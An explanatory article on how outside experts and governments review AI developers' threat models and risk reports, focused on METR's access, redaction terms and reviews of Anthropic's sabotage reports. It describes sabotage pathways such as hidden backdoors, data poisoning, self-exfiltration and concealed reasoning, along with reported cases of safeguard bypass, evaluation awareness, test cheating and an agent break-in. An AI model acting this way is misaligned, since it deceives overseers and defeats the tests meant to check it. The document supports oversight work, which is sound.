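# External expert and government review of AI developers' threat models

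## What a threat model is, and who outside the company checks it

A threat model is an explicit account of how a serious harm could happen: who would cause it, by which steps, what an AI system would contribute, and which safeguards could prevent it. The term comes from computer security, where engineers work out how an intruder might get in before they decide what to protect. Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use threat models to decide which dangers to test for and how worried to be about the results. A threat model usually contains several risk pathways, each a separate route to the harm.

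One reason for outsiders to check a threat model written by the developer is that the developer has a commercial interest in releasing the product. Another is that few software companies employ people who have handled dangerous pathogens or tracked criminal hacking groups, and a threat model is only as good as its author's knowledge of such threats.

### From threat model to release decision

Testers use a threat model to design their tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of harm from an inexperienced attacker. In that case, the test questions should imitate an inexperienced user, perhaps by reusing real conversations between such people and AI systems. The institute also found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the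 others. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless stand-in task, and someone has to show that it resembles the real one.

Developers compare test results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how developers derive this threshold. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each danger it tracks and sets two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives meaningful help to a novice making a known threat, and "Critical" when, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.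 OpenAI's policy rules out deploying a "High" model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and requires such safeguards during development for a "Critical" model.

The release decision comes last, and it often depends on what the tests could not rule out. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. At some companies, a model can still be released after crossing a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise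 that the company will follow those recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

Developers publish this reasoning in three kinds of document. A safety framework is the standing policy, which sets out the dangers a company watches for, the thresholds, and the response when a model reaches them. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk from a company's models is at a stated level. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and commits to explaining in it how the company chose its threat models, what risk remains after safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in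 eight numbered claims, one of which is that the threat modelling is itself sufficient.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a developer fears that criminals will use its model to break into company networks and demand ransom. It estimates the expected harm per year as a product:

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance that the model materially helps × chance of success given that help × damage per success

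The developer will hold back the model if the answer exceeds $50 million.

| Factor (all figures invented) | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the model materially helps | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of success given that help | 5% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $80 million |

The developer estimates that the model would help in 200 attempts, 10 of which would succeed and cause $20 million in harm. That is below the $50 million limit, so the rule allows the release. A reviewer then checks the developer's estimate that the model gives useful help in 10% of attempts, and finds that the developer tested its safety filter only on single, openly malicious questions. Attackers who split the job into innocent-looking pieces get useful help four times as often. The reviewer changes the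 10% to 40%, which raises the estimated harm to $80 million, and the same rule now blocks the release.

Some of these attackers would have succeeded without the model. If 2% of the attempts would have worked anyway, the model accounts for only three of the five percentage points, and the harm it adds is $12 million on the developer's figures and $48 million on the reviewer's, which is just under the $50 million threshold. The two sides therefore also need to settle whether the threshold applies to all the harm in which the model had a part or only to the harm it added, a detail that may be missing from a careless report.

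Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind, each for a different type of attack, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models' factors differ slightly from those above: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. The team estimated each factor for a world with almost no AI assistance, then estimated how it would shift as AI systems scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. For one type of attack, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. The team also used language models in the role of experts to produce estimates at larger scale. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

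In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm, and no single factor explained most of the rise. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. This is a problem because quantities have no upper limit, and an error in one carries directly into the harm estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they publish so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. This gives the method a clear advantage over a capability threshold alone, which shows that a model can do something but doesn't measure how much harm follows or how much of it a safeguard removes.

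### What a reviewer can find wrong

A reviewer can find four kinds of fault in a threat model and the case built on it: a missing pathway, a wrong assumption about what holds attackers back, a threshold set at the wrong level, and a conclusion the evidence does not support.

Missing pathways are the hardest to notice, since nothing on the page points to them. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of speeding up dangerous research, because it could not fully automate the work. METR pointed out in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that AI might run all the experiments while people still chose the direction, and that progress could accelerate enormously without full automation. Whole subjects can also be missing. METR's 2025 comparison listed hacking among the dangers that Anthropic's policy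 then covered, but the July 2026 version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and none for cyberattacks. Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe catastrophes, so this may be a choice of scope. A reviewer who is given one section of a risk report to check has little occasion to question the policy's scope. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

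The reviewer in the worked example found a wrong assumption about a filter meant to hold attackers back. The obstacle can also lie outside the model. Anthropic bases its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on the scarcity of expertise. A model crosses it when a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This makes sense if expertise is the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is skilled lab work, a model with a specialist's knowledge may add less danger than the threshold implies. If capable people already exist and lack only time or confidence, a much weaker model might be enough help. Deciding which obstacle matters most takes someone who knows how such weapons programmes succeed and fail.

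A threshold can be wrong even when every estimate is right. In the worked example, raising the threshold from $50 million to $100 million would let the release go ahead again, even on the reviewer's numbers. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help and still fall short of the new threshold. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, but a reader who learns only that a model has not met it won't know that it changed. People also disagree about whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)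 agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A conclusion can also be true but badly supported. In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its own conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use without reports of trouble. The weak support matters because the developer may use the same argument for its next model, when such outside evidence may be missing.

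### Testing, reviewing and assessing afresh

Outsiders may test a model, review the developer's argument, or produce a rival assessment. These activities are worth distinguishing, though news reports tend to call them all "evaluation".

Testers run the model and measure what it does. They may set it automated tasks, ask specialists to probe it, or compare how people perform with and without it. Good tests can expose an ability that the developer missed, but they cannot show that the developer has thought of every route to harm. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for tests to certify a system as safe.

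Reviewers of the argument read the developer's written case and ask whether the conclusion follows. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this work as tracing the reasoning step by step to find weak inferences and unstated assumptions. A reviewer might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) took this approach in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal report. This kind of review takes comparatively little work, but a reviewer who sees only the report has to accept many of its facts without checking them.

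In a rival assessment, outsiders start from the question rather than the developer's answer. They gather their own evidence, choose their own pathways and reach their own estimate, which may differ from the company's. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined non-public evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A rival assessment is the best way to find a pathway the developer missed, but it also needs the most access. In METR's case, Anthropic removed from the published text most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

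In practice these activities overlap, and a document's name can be misleading. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) published a summary of its "predeployment evaluation". The evaluators ran a few tests of their own over ten business days, but their main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. The Frontier Model Forum describes another arrangement, in which outsiders provide expertise or staff for a developer's own tests. This can greatly improve the tests without providing an independent check on them.

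### The reviewers and how they came to the work

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR test models and examine risk reports, mostly by agreement with the developer. Government institutes test models against their own threat models and can draw on national-security knowledge. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists do paid work on the danger in their own field. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Regulators in the European Union, China and the United States act under legal authority. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

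Outside testing of this kind began with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions. It warned that a reliable judgment would require the final model and the freedom to train it further, in a passage reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. In November, governments held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain began building its testing team. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks but agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", wording that a commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found quite soft. Outside review of written arguments began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage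 Risk Report* (2025). Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) announced plans to place evaluators from the consulting firm inside Anthropic's offices, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) reported that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

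## What reviewers are allowed to see and to publish

Outside reviewers usually work under an agreement with the developer that sets what they may see and how much of it they may publish. Reviewers who are given more access are not always free to publish more. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November 2026 assessment.

### Levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts access to a model by depth. An evaluator with black-box access can only put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access extends to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training data and the development documents. This scale mostly covers access to the model, but someone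 checking a threat model also needs to know what the company's staff assume and how they work.

An evaluator using the public interface has roughly the same access as a criminal with an account, which is enough to test a developer's assumption that its filters will hold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, in which Britain's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused the task or had too little computing time. When the institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget.

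Testing a model without its safeguards lets evaluators distinguish tasks it can't do from tasks it refuses to do. This can expose unsupported conclusions, such as a developer placing a model below a capability threshold only because it refused the questions. It also gives some idea of what an attacker would gain by bypassing the filters.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and reading the raw text can change how reviewers interpret a good result. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has shared this text with METR and with Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 encountered information that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of the samples the reasoning contained at least moderate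 signs that the model suspected an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison samples. A developer that cited only the correct answers would overstate what the test shows.

A reviewer with the unredacted risk report can compare the company's private doubts with its public wording. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company expressed less certainty in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to two.

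Questions to staff can uncover assumptions that nobody wrote down. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI models, METR sent the company an "assurance checklist" of statements to confirm or deny. One statement was that training had not rewarded the model for keeping suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning text. A model trained that way could look innocent to anyone monitoring it. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

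To check whether the written answers were honest, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them and arranged private interviews with staff who had not yet seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but a single interview is a weak check. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into its models.

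Employee-like access gives reviewers the best chance of finding a missing pathway, because they no longer depend on the company to know which questions matter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor. Whether it could succeed depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use and on how staff respond to an alarm, and nobody can learn either by testing the finished model. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

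Developers publish their safety frameworks, so a specialist can criticise a badly placed threshold without inside access. Such access helps reviewers find out whether staff chose the threshold before or after they knew how the model would score.

### The terms METR worked under

A developer may have the right to read a reviewer's text before it is published (publication review), to remove confidential information from it (a redaction right), or to stop publication altogether (a veto). METR's agreements have combined these rights in different ways.

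| Work | What METR could see | The developer's control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: review of Anthropic's first sabotage report | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Mutual nondisclosure and publication review | Anthropic made no changes |
| March 2026: review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction right and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
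| May 2026: pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Leading internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Redaction right and silent withdrawal, but no approval of the public report | Companies removed some supporting detail |
| October 2026: METR team inside Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Redaction right, no veto | METR is to publish its results |
| November 2026: assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Redaction right, which METR could disclose | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

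In 2025 METR considered publication review reasonable because the material was so sensitive. It had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of sensitive information and would not try to approve conclusions about risk. The next agreement was more explicit and gave Anthropic more power. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had a general veto, which METR said it wanted to remove from future agreements. Anthropic obtained only one change, to a passage that revealed too much about the differences between two models. METR's main conclusions did not depend on that passage.

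The four-company pilot gave companies no veto, but any company could withdraw silently before it had approved the use of its non-public information. In one respect this was worse for the public than the March review, when METR was free to tell people that the review was under way, so they might have noticed if it was never published. The pilot report names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth began and then left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the remaining ones will make the industry look safer than it is.

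Under the pilot's terms, METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it did not mention some interesting details that companies removed. The companies received a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR also said that, to protect its working relationships, it was slow to contest redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. No contract term required any of this, so removing the veto would not necessarily change it.

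In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in the Japanese newspaper article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company has no veto over publication. METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, published on October 20, five days after the announcement, was done under the older terms, which gave Anthropic a veto.

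The November assessment began before the announcement. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted the text and say whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

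OpenAI signed agreements for embedded work with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research described for its team of six. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but if an employee contradicts the official account, OpenAI decides whether to confirm the contradiction, and Apollo may have no other way to prove it. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level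 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Reviews that never appear

Some outside assessments go only to the company. METR wrote a private report for each participant in the pilot before it wrote the public one. At OpenAI, the evaluator Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models mainly for the company's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Advice from a confidential panel of experts may leave no text for anyone to check. The developer can then truthfully announce that it consulted outside experts even if they objected.

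It is hard to estimate how common this is, partly because evaluators promise to keep the relationship itself secret. Under METR's confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer has provided an unreleased model. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is. METR also warns staff against denying that they have access to a model, because a few such denials would reveal which ones they do have. Staff must base any comments about AI developers on public information, which may prevent the best-informed outsiders from saying much about a company.

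METR lists fifteen published evaluation reports, twelve of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, involved no company, so no company could edit them. xAI has also given METR access, but the list includes no report on an xAI model. This is not evidence that a review was suppressed, because METR also uses such access for research and engineering. However, a suppressed review would not appear on a list of published reports.

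### Four tests of a redaction

When a developer removes passages from its own risk report, a reviewer who has read the original can tell the public whether the removals are reasonable. METR used four tests for this in its first two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports:

- **Scope:** how much the company removed, and what kind of information it was.
- **Justification:** whether the public reason for each removal is the right one.
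- **Balance:** whether the company's legitimate interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text bears on any substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the company.

In 2025 the removals were fairly small and covered details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. Anthropic marked each removal in the text, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew that the rest was intact. METR agreed that misuse and commercial sensitivity were genuine reasons for the removals. The removals also seemed justified, since publishing the details would have added little to transparency or safety. METR did find that information about the differences between models mattered to its assessment. It asked for a public summary, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

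The March 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property, though METR found that one of these covered commercially sensitive information that wasn't intellectual property. The fifth was for "public safety", which METR thought should have read "public safety and operational security". METR accepted all five but thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of the redacted material had much influence on METR's conclusions.

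These tests apply only to text that the company wrote and then removed. A company can also leave information out from the start, so a report without redactions can be less open than one with several. When METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) in May, there were no marked redactions to judge, and METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to omit other evidence.

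In November, Anthropic redacted METR's own text. The redactions were extensive, and the information removed was plainly material. Anthropic justified the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the missing material hard to describe without giving it away. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. This ambiguity makes the loss more serious, because readers have to rely on METR's judgment about evidence that competent people could interpret differently. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

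### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents embedded evaluators, who see the confidential material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, as a substitute for full disclosure. The risk of misuse is easy to accept as a reason for withholding, for example, a working method of evading a monitor. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason from the public's point of view, but without some protection for trade secrets, a company would have little reason to give outsiders access voluntarily.

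Someone could also steal or damage a model by exploiting an evaluator's access to it. The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues, which drew on 39 experts and three workshops, lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login credentials, and access that persists when it should have ended. It gives each risk an indicative severity for each of six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. It also matches the risks with precautions, such as granting the minimum access for a limited time, and says whether the developer, the evaluator or both should take them. The severity ratings are expert judgments rather than counts of actual breaches, and Google supported the project.

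METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

Such incidents justify care about where evaluators keep a developer's secrets, but they do not justify showing evaluators less. Anthropic has METR staff work on company equipment, which may reduce the risk of theft while letting them see more. That risk also does not justify letting a company control an evaluator's conclusions, because redacting particular secrets is enough to prevent a leak, and a veto adds only the power to suppress the rest of the report.

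### Whether the public needs the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks that trusted evaluators with private access are not enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" a company's claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She therefore thinks evaluators should act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can so that readers can form their own views.

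Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which legal and social obstacles make difficult to do privately. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and would probably balance safety and speed differently because they gain less from fast progress. The public could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that METR's own report on the break-in left out its prompts and code.

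The first benefit Cotra describes conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the November redactions, since both concern what other developers would learn. How far they conflict depends on the subject. A detailed account of how a monitor missed a misbehaving agent would help other companies build better monitors and would probably do little to help them train stronger models. An explanation of why one company's research has sped up could show other companies how to speed up theirs. Cotra's argument is therefore more persuasive for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about the pace of research. Even if evidence about the pace of research stays hidden from the public, a second evaluator with the same access as METR could check whether METR had interpreted it sensibly.

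In its guidance, OpenAI proposes a more modest kind of openness. It asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports, what the tasks involved, which version of the model and safeguards they tested, how much computing time they allowed, how they drew out the model's best performance, and how they checked for misleading results. METR found such results in its evaluation of GPT-5.4. The model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

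A reader with all these details could judge a test of a model's capabilities, though OpenAI leaves open how to evaluate misalignment. The company also makes the details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and does not say who should decide when such concerns apply. Under the agreements that METR and Apollo have described, the developer makes that decision first.

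## Reviews of a developer's written risk report

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic. It agreed with the company about the overall level of risk in all five, but in most of them it thought the company's argument did not fully support that conclusion.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR's main reservation |
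|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk | Agreed | Some overconfident reasoning |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agreed | Evidence inadequate |
| October 2026: misalignment in the models of July 2026 | Low risk | Agreed, as a best guess | Evidence far from adequate |
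| November 2026: automated research by the models of July 2026 | Low risk | Agreed | Warning threshold plausibly crossed |

### Checking an argument claim by claim

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's safety framework might later impose. It covers sabotage, which Anthropic defines as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It does not cover misuse by people, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

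Anthropic described nine risk pathways. In four of them the model corrupts the company's own work: it does safety research badly on purpose, sabotages particular safety projects, hides backdoors in code, or poisons the data used to train later models. In the other five it leaks the company's secrets, copies itself out and operates independently, keeps running inside the company without permission, sabotages research at another AI developer, or distorts decisions in a major government. For each pathway Anthropic named the factors that reduce the danger and estimated their strength. It also made three general claims that would lower the risk on every pathway:

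- Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR assessed whether Anthropic had explained the evidence for each claim clearly and completely (adequacy of information), whether the reasoning supported the claim (analytical rigour), and whether METR itself agreed with the claim, using evidence from any source. Because agreement and rigour are assessed separately, a reviewer can accept a claim but reject the argument for it. METR graded information and rigour as "sufficient", "non-critical" or "critical". "Non-critical" meant a significant fault that did not invalidate the main conclusion, and "critical" meant a fault serious enough for METR to reject that conclusion. METR gave no critical grades in this review or in the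 next two.

METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways. For two of them, the sabotage of particular safety projects and the poisoning of training data, it found a significant gap in the information because Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take. METR pointed out that existing systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage if the company took no precautions at all. METR fully agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks and "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

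Reviewing a report at this level of detail exposes weak evidence that a summary would hide. Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked with malicious instructions as a sign that its competence was limited. METR considered this almost irrelevant, since a model can be both easy to trick and capable. Anthropic had also cited exercises in which auditors found faults that researchers had planted in a model. METR replied that the planted faults were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them gave little evidence of whether the auditors could find a rare or subtle one. Anthropic also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then give it less to do. METR thought a misaligned model might have good reason to hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

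METR also found it hard to tell which evidence mattered most. It asked Anthropic to say which findings would change the conclusion if they were wrong. Without this information, a reviewer may spend days on a point that doesn't affect the conclusion.

### The assurance checklist

METR introduced the assurance checklist, a list of statements for a developer to confirm or deny, in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

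The checklist that METR sent Anthropic for the sabotage review included these statements, in plain terms:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores for dangerous abilities.
- The model had no unusual features that METR didn't know about, such as a notepad shared between many copies.
- It did no complex thinking outside the text that people could read.
- Nobody knew of a reason why its written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
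- Nobody had seen it play dumb in tests at any stage of training, and the company had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance that the company had seen.

A false answer to any of these questions would undermine a particular piece of evidence. If a model could think at length without writing anything down, finding nothing worrying in its written reasoning would prove very little. If it performed much better with a tool that METR had never seen, METR's scores would understate its abilities.

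Anthropic found volunteers for METR's cross-check interviews through an open call to employees, and METR could also contact other employees privately. Anthropic therefore did not fully control who spoke to METR, though METR completed only one interview before publishing. The checklist answers remain confidential, so nobody outside Anthropic and METR can compare them with information that emerges later.

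### The answer that Anthropic corrected

Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4's written reasoning, which showed few signs of bad intent, as evidence that the model had no hidden motive. Training can accidentally weaken this evidence. If trainers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

Anthropic first called this kind of pressure on Opus 4 negligible, then corrected its answer and revised its report when METR asked for details. METR also asked for details on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, and any reports from whistleblowers.

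METR still found a significant problem with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. It thought that a model might not need to write down simple thoughts about misaligned goals, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. A model might also behave well because it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. METR concluded that Anthropic had overstated how reliable its tests of the model's goals were. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but it still agreed that the risk was very low, given Opus 4's limited abilities and reassuring experience with earlier models.

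The correction had some effect outside the report. Anthropic later explained publicly, in the Haiku 4.5 system card, how it had handled this kind of pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models. METR had recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on the reasoning, and it found Anthropic's proposed steps for future models promising.

This is the clearest case in the five reviews of a reviewer's question changing the facts behind an assessment. Anthropic apparently hadn't looked closely enough before giving its first answer, but the mistake looks honest, since the company went back to check and reported a result that weakened its own case. METR could not have found the mistake by testing the finished model, and might have missed it if it had accepted "negligible" as a reply.

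### What the issue counts measure

An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the published issues were new, so METR must have removed more than 11 of the original 23. It may have removed an issue because Anthropic improved its text or because Anthropic provided information that answered the objection. Anthropic also addressed some points that METR had raised only in conversation. METR did not publish the earlier version, so readers cannot compare the two.

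The next time, METR published its reviews of both versions of the report. Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. METR replied with a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic sent back a revised report six days later. In its summary, METR advised readers to use the earlier review, because it covered the report as Anthropic had first written it. Publishing both reviews is a good rule, because if a reviewer publishes only the final one, a developer can submit a weak argument, let the reviewer repair it, and appear to have been careful from the start.

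Between the two versions, METR removed two significant and six minor issues. In one of the significant issues, METR had objected that Anthropic based a central argument mainly on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, when earlier stages could also produce misalignment. In the other, METR had asked for testable claims about which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. Six significant and nine minor issues remained.

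The most important remaining issue was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to look for bad behaviour, and METR expected models to be able to recognise them as artificial. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. This was the lowest level of agreement METR gave to any claim in the review.

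METR also noticed that the 2026 report omitted a condition Anthropic had stated in 2025, that its argument would hold only if no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. METR wanted the condition restored because another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage.

METR softened some of its objections because of information that the public never saw. For example, it had a significant issue with Anthropic's evidence on whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. METR downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic described further scans of the tasks and a basic human check of the 4% that the original scan had failed to cover.

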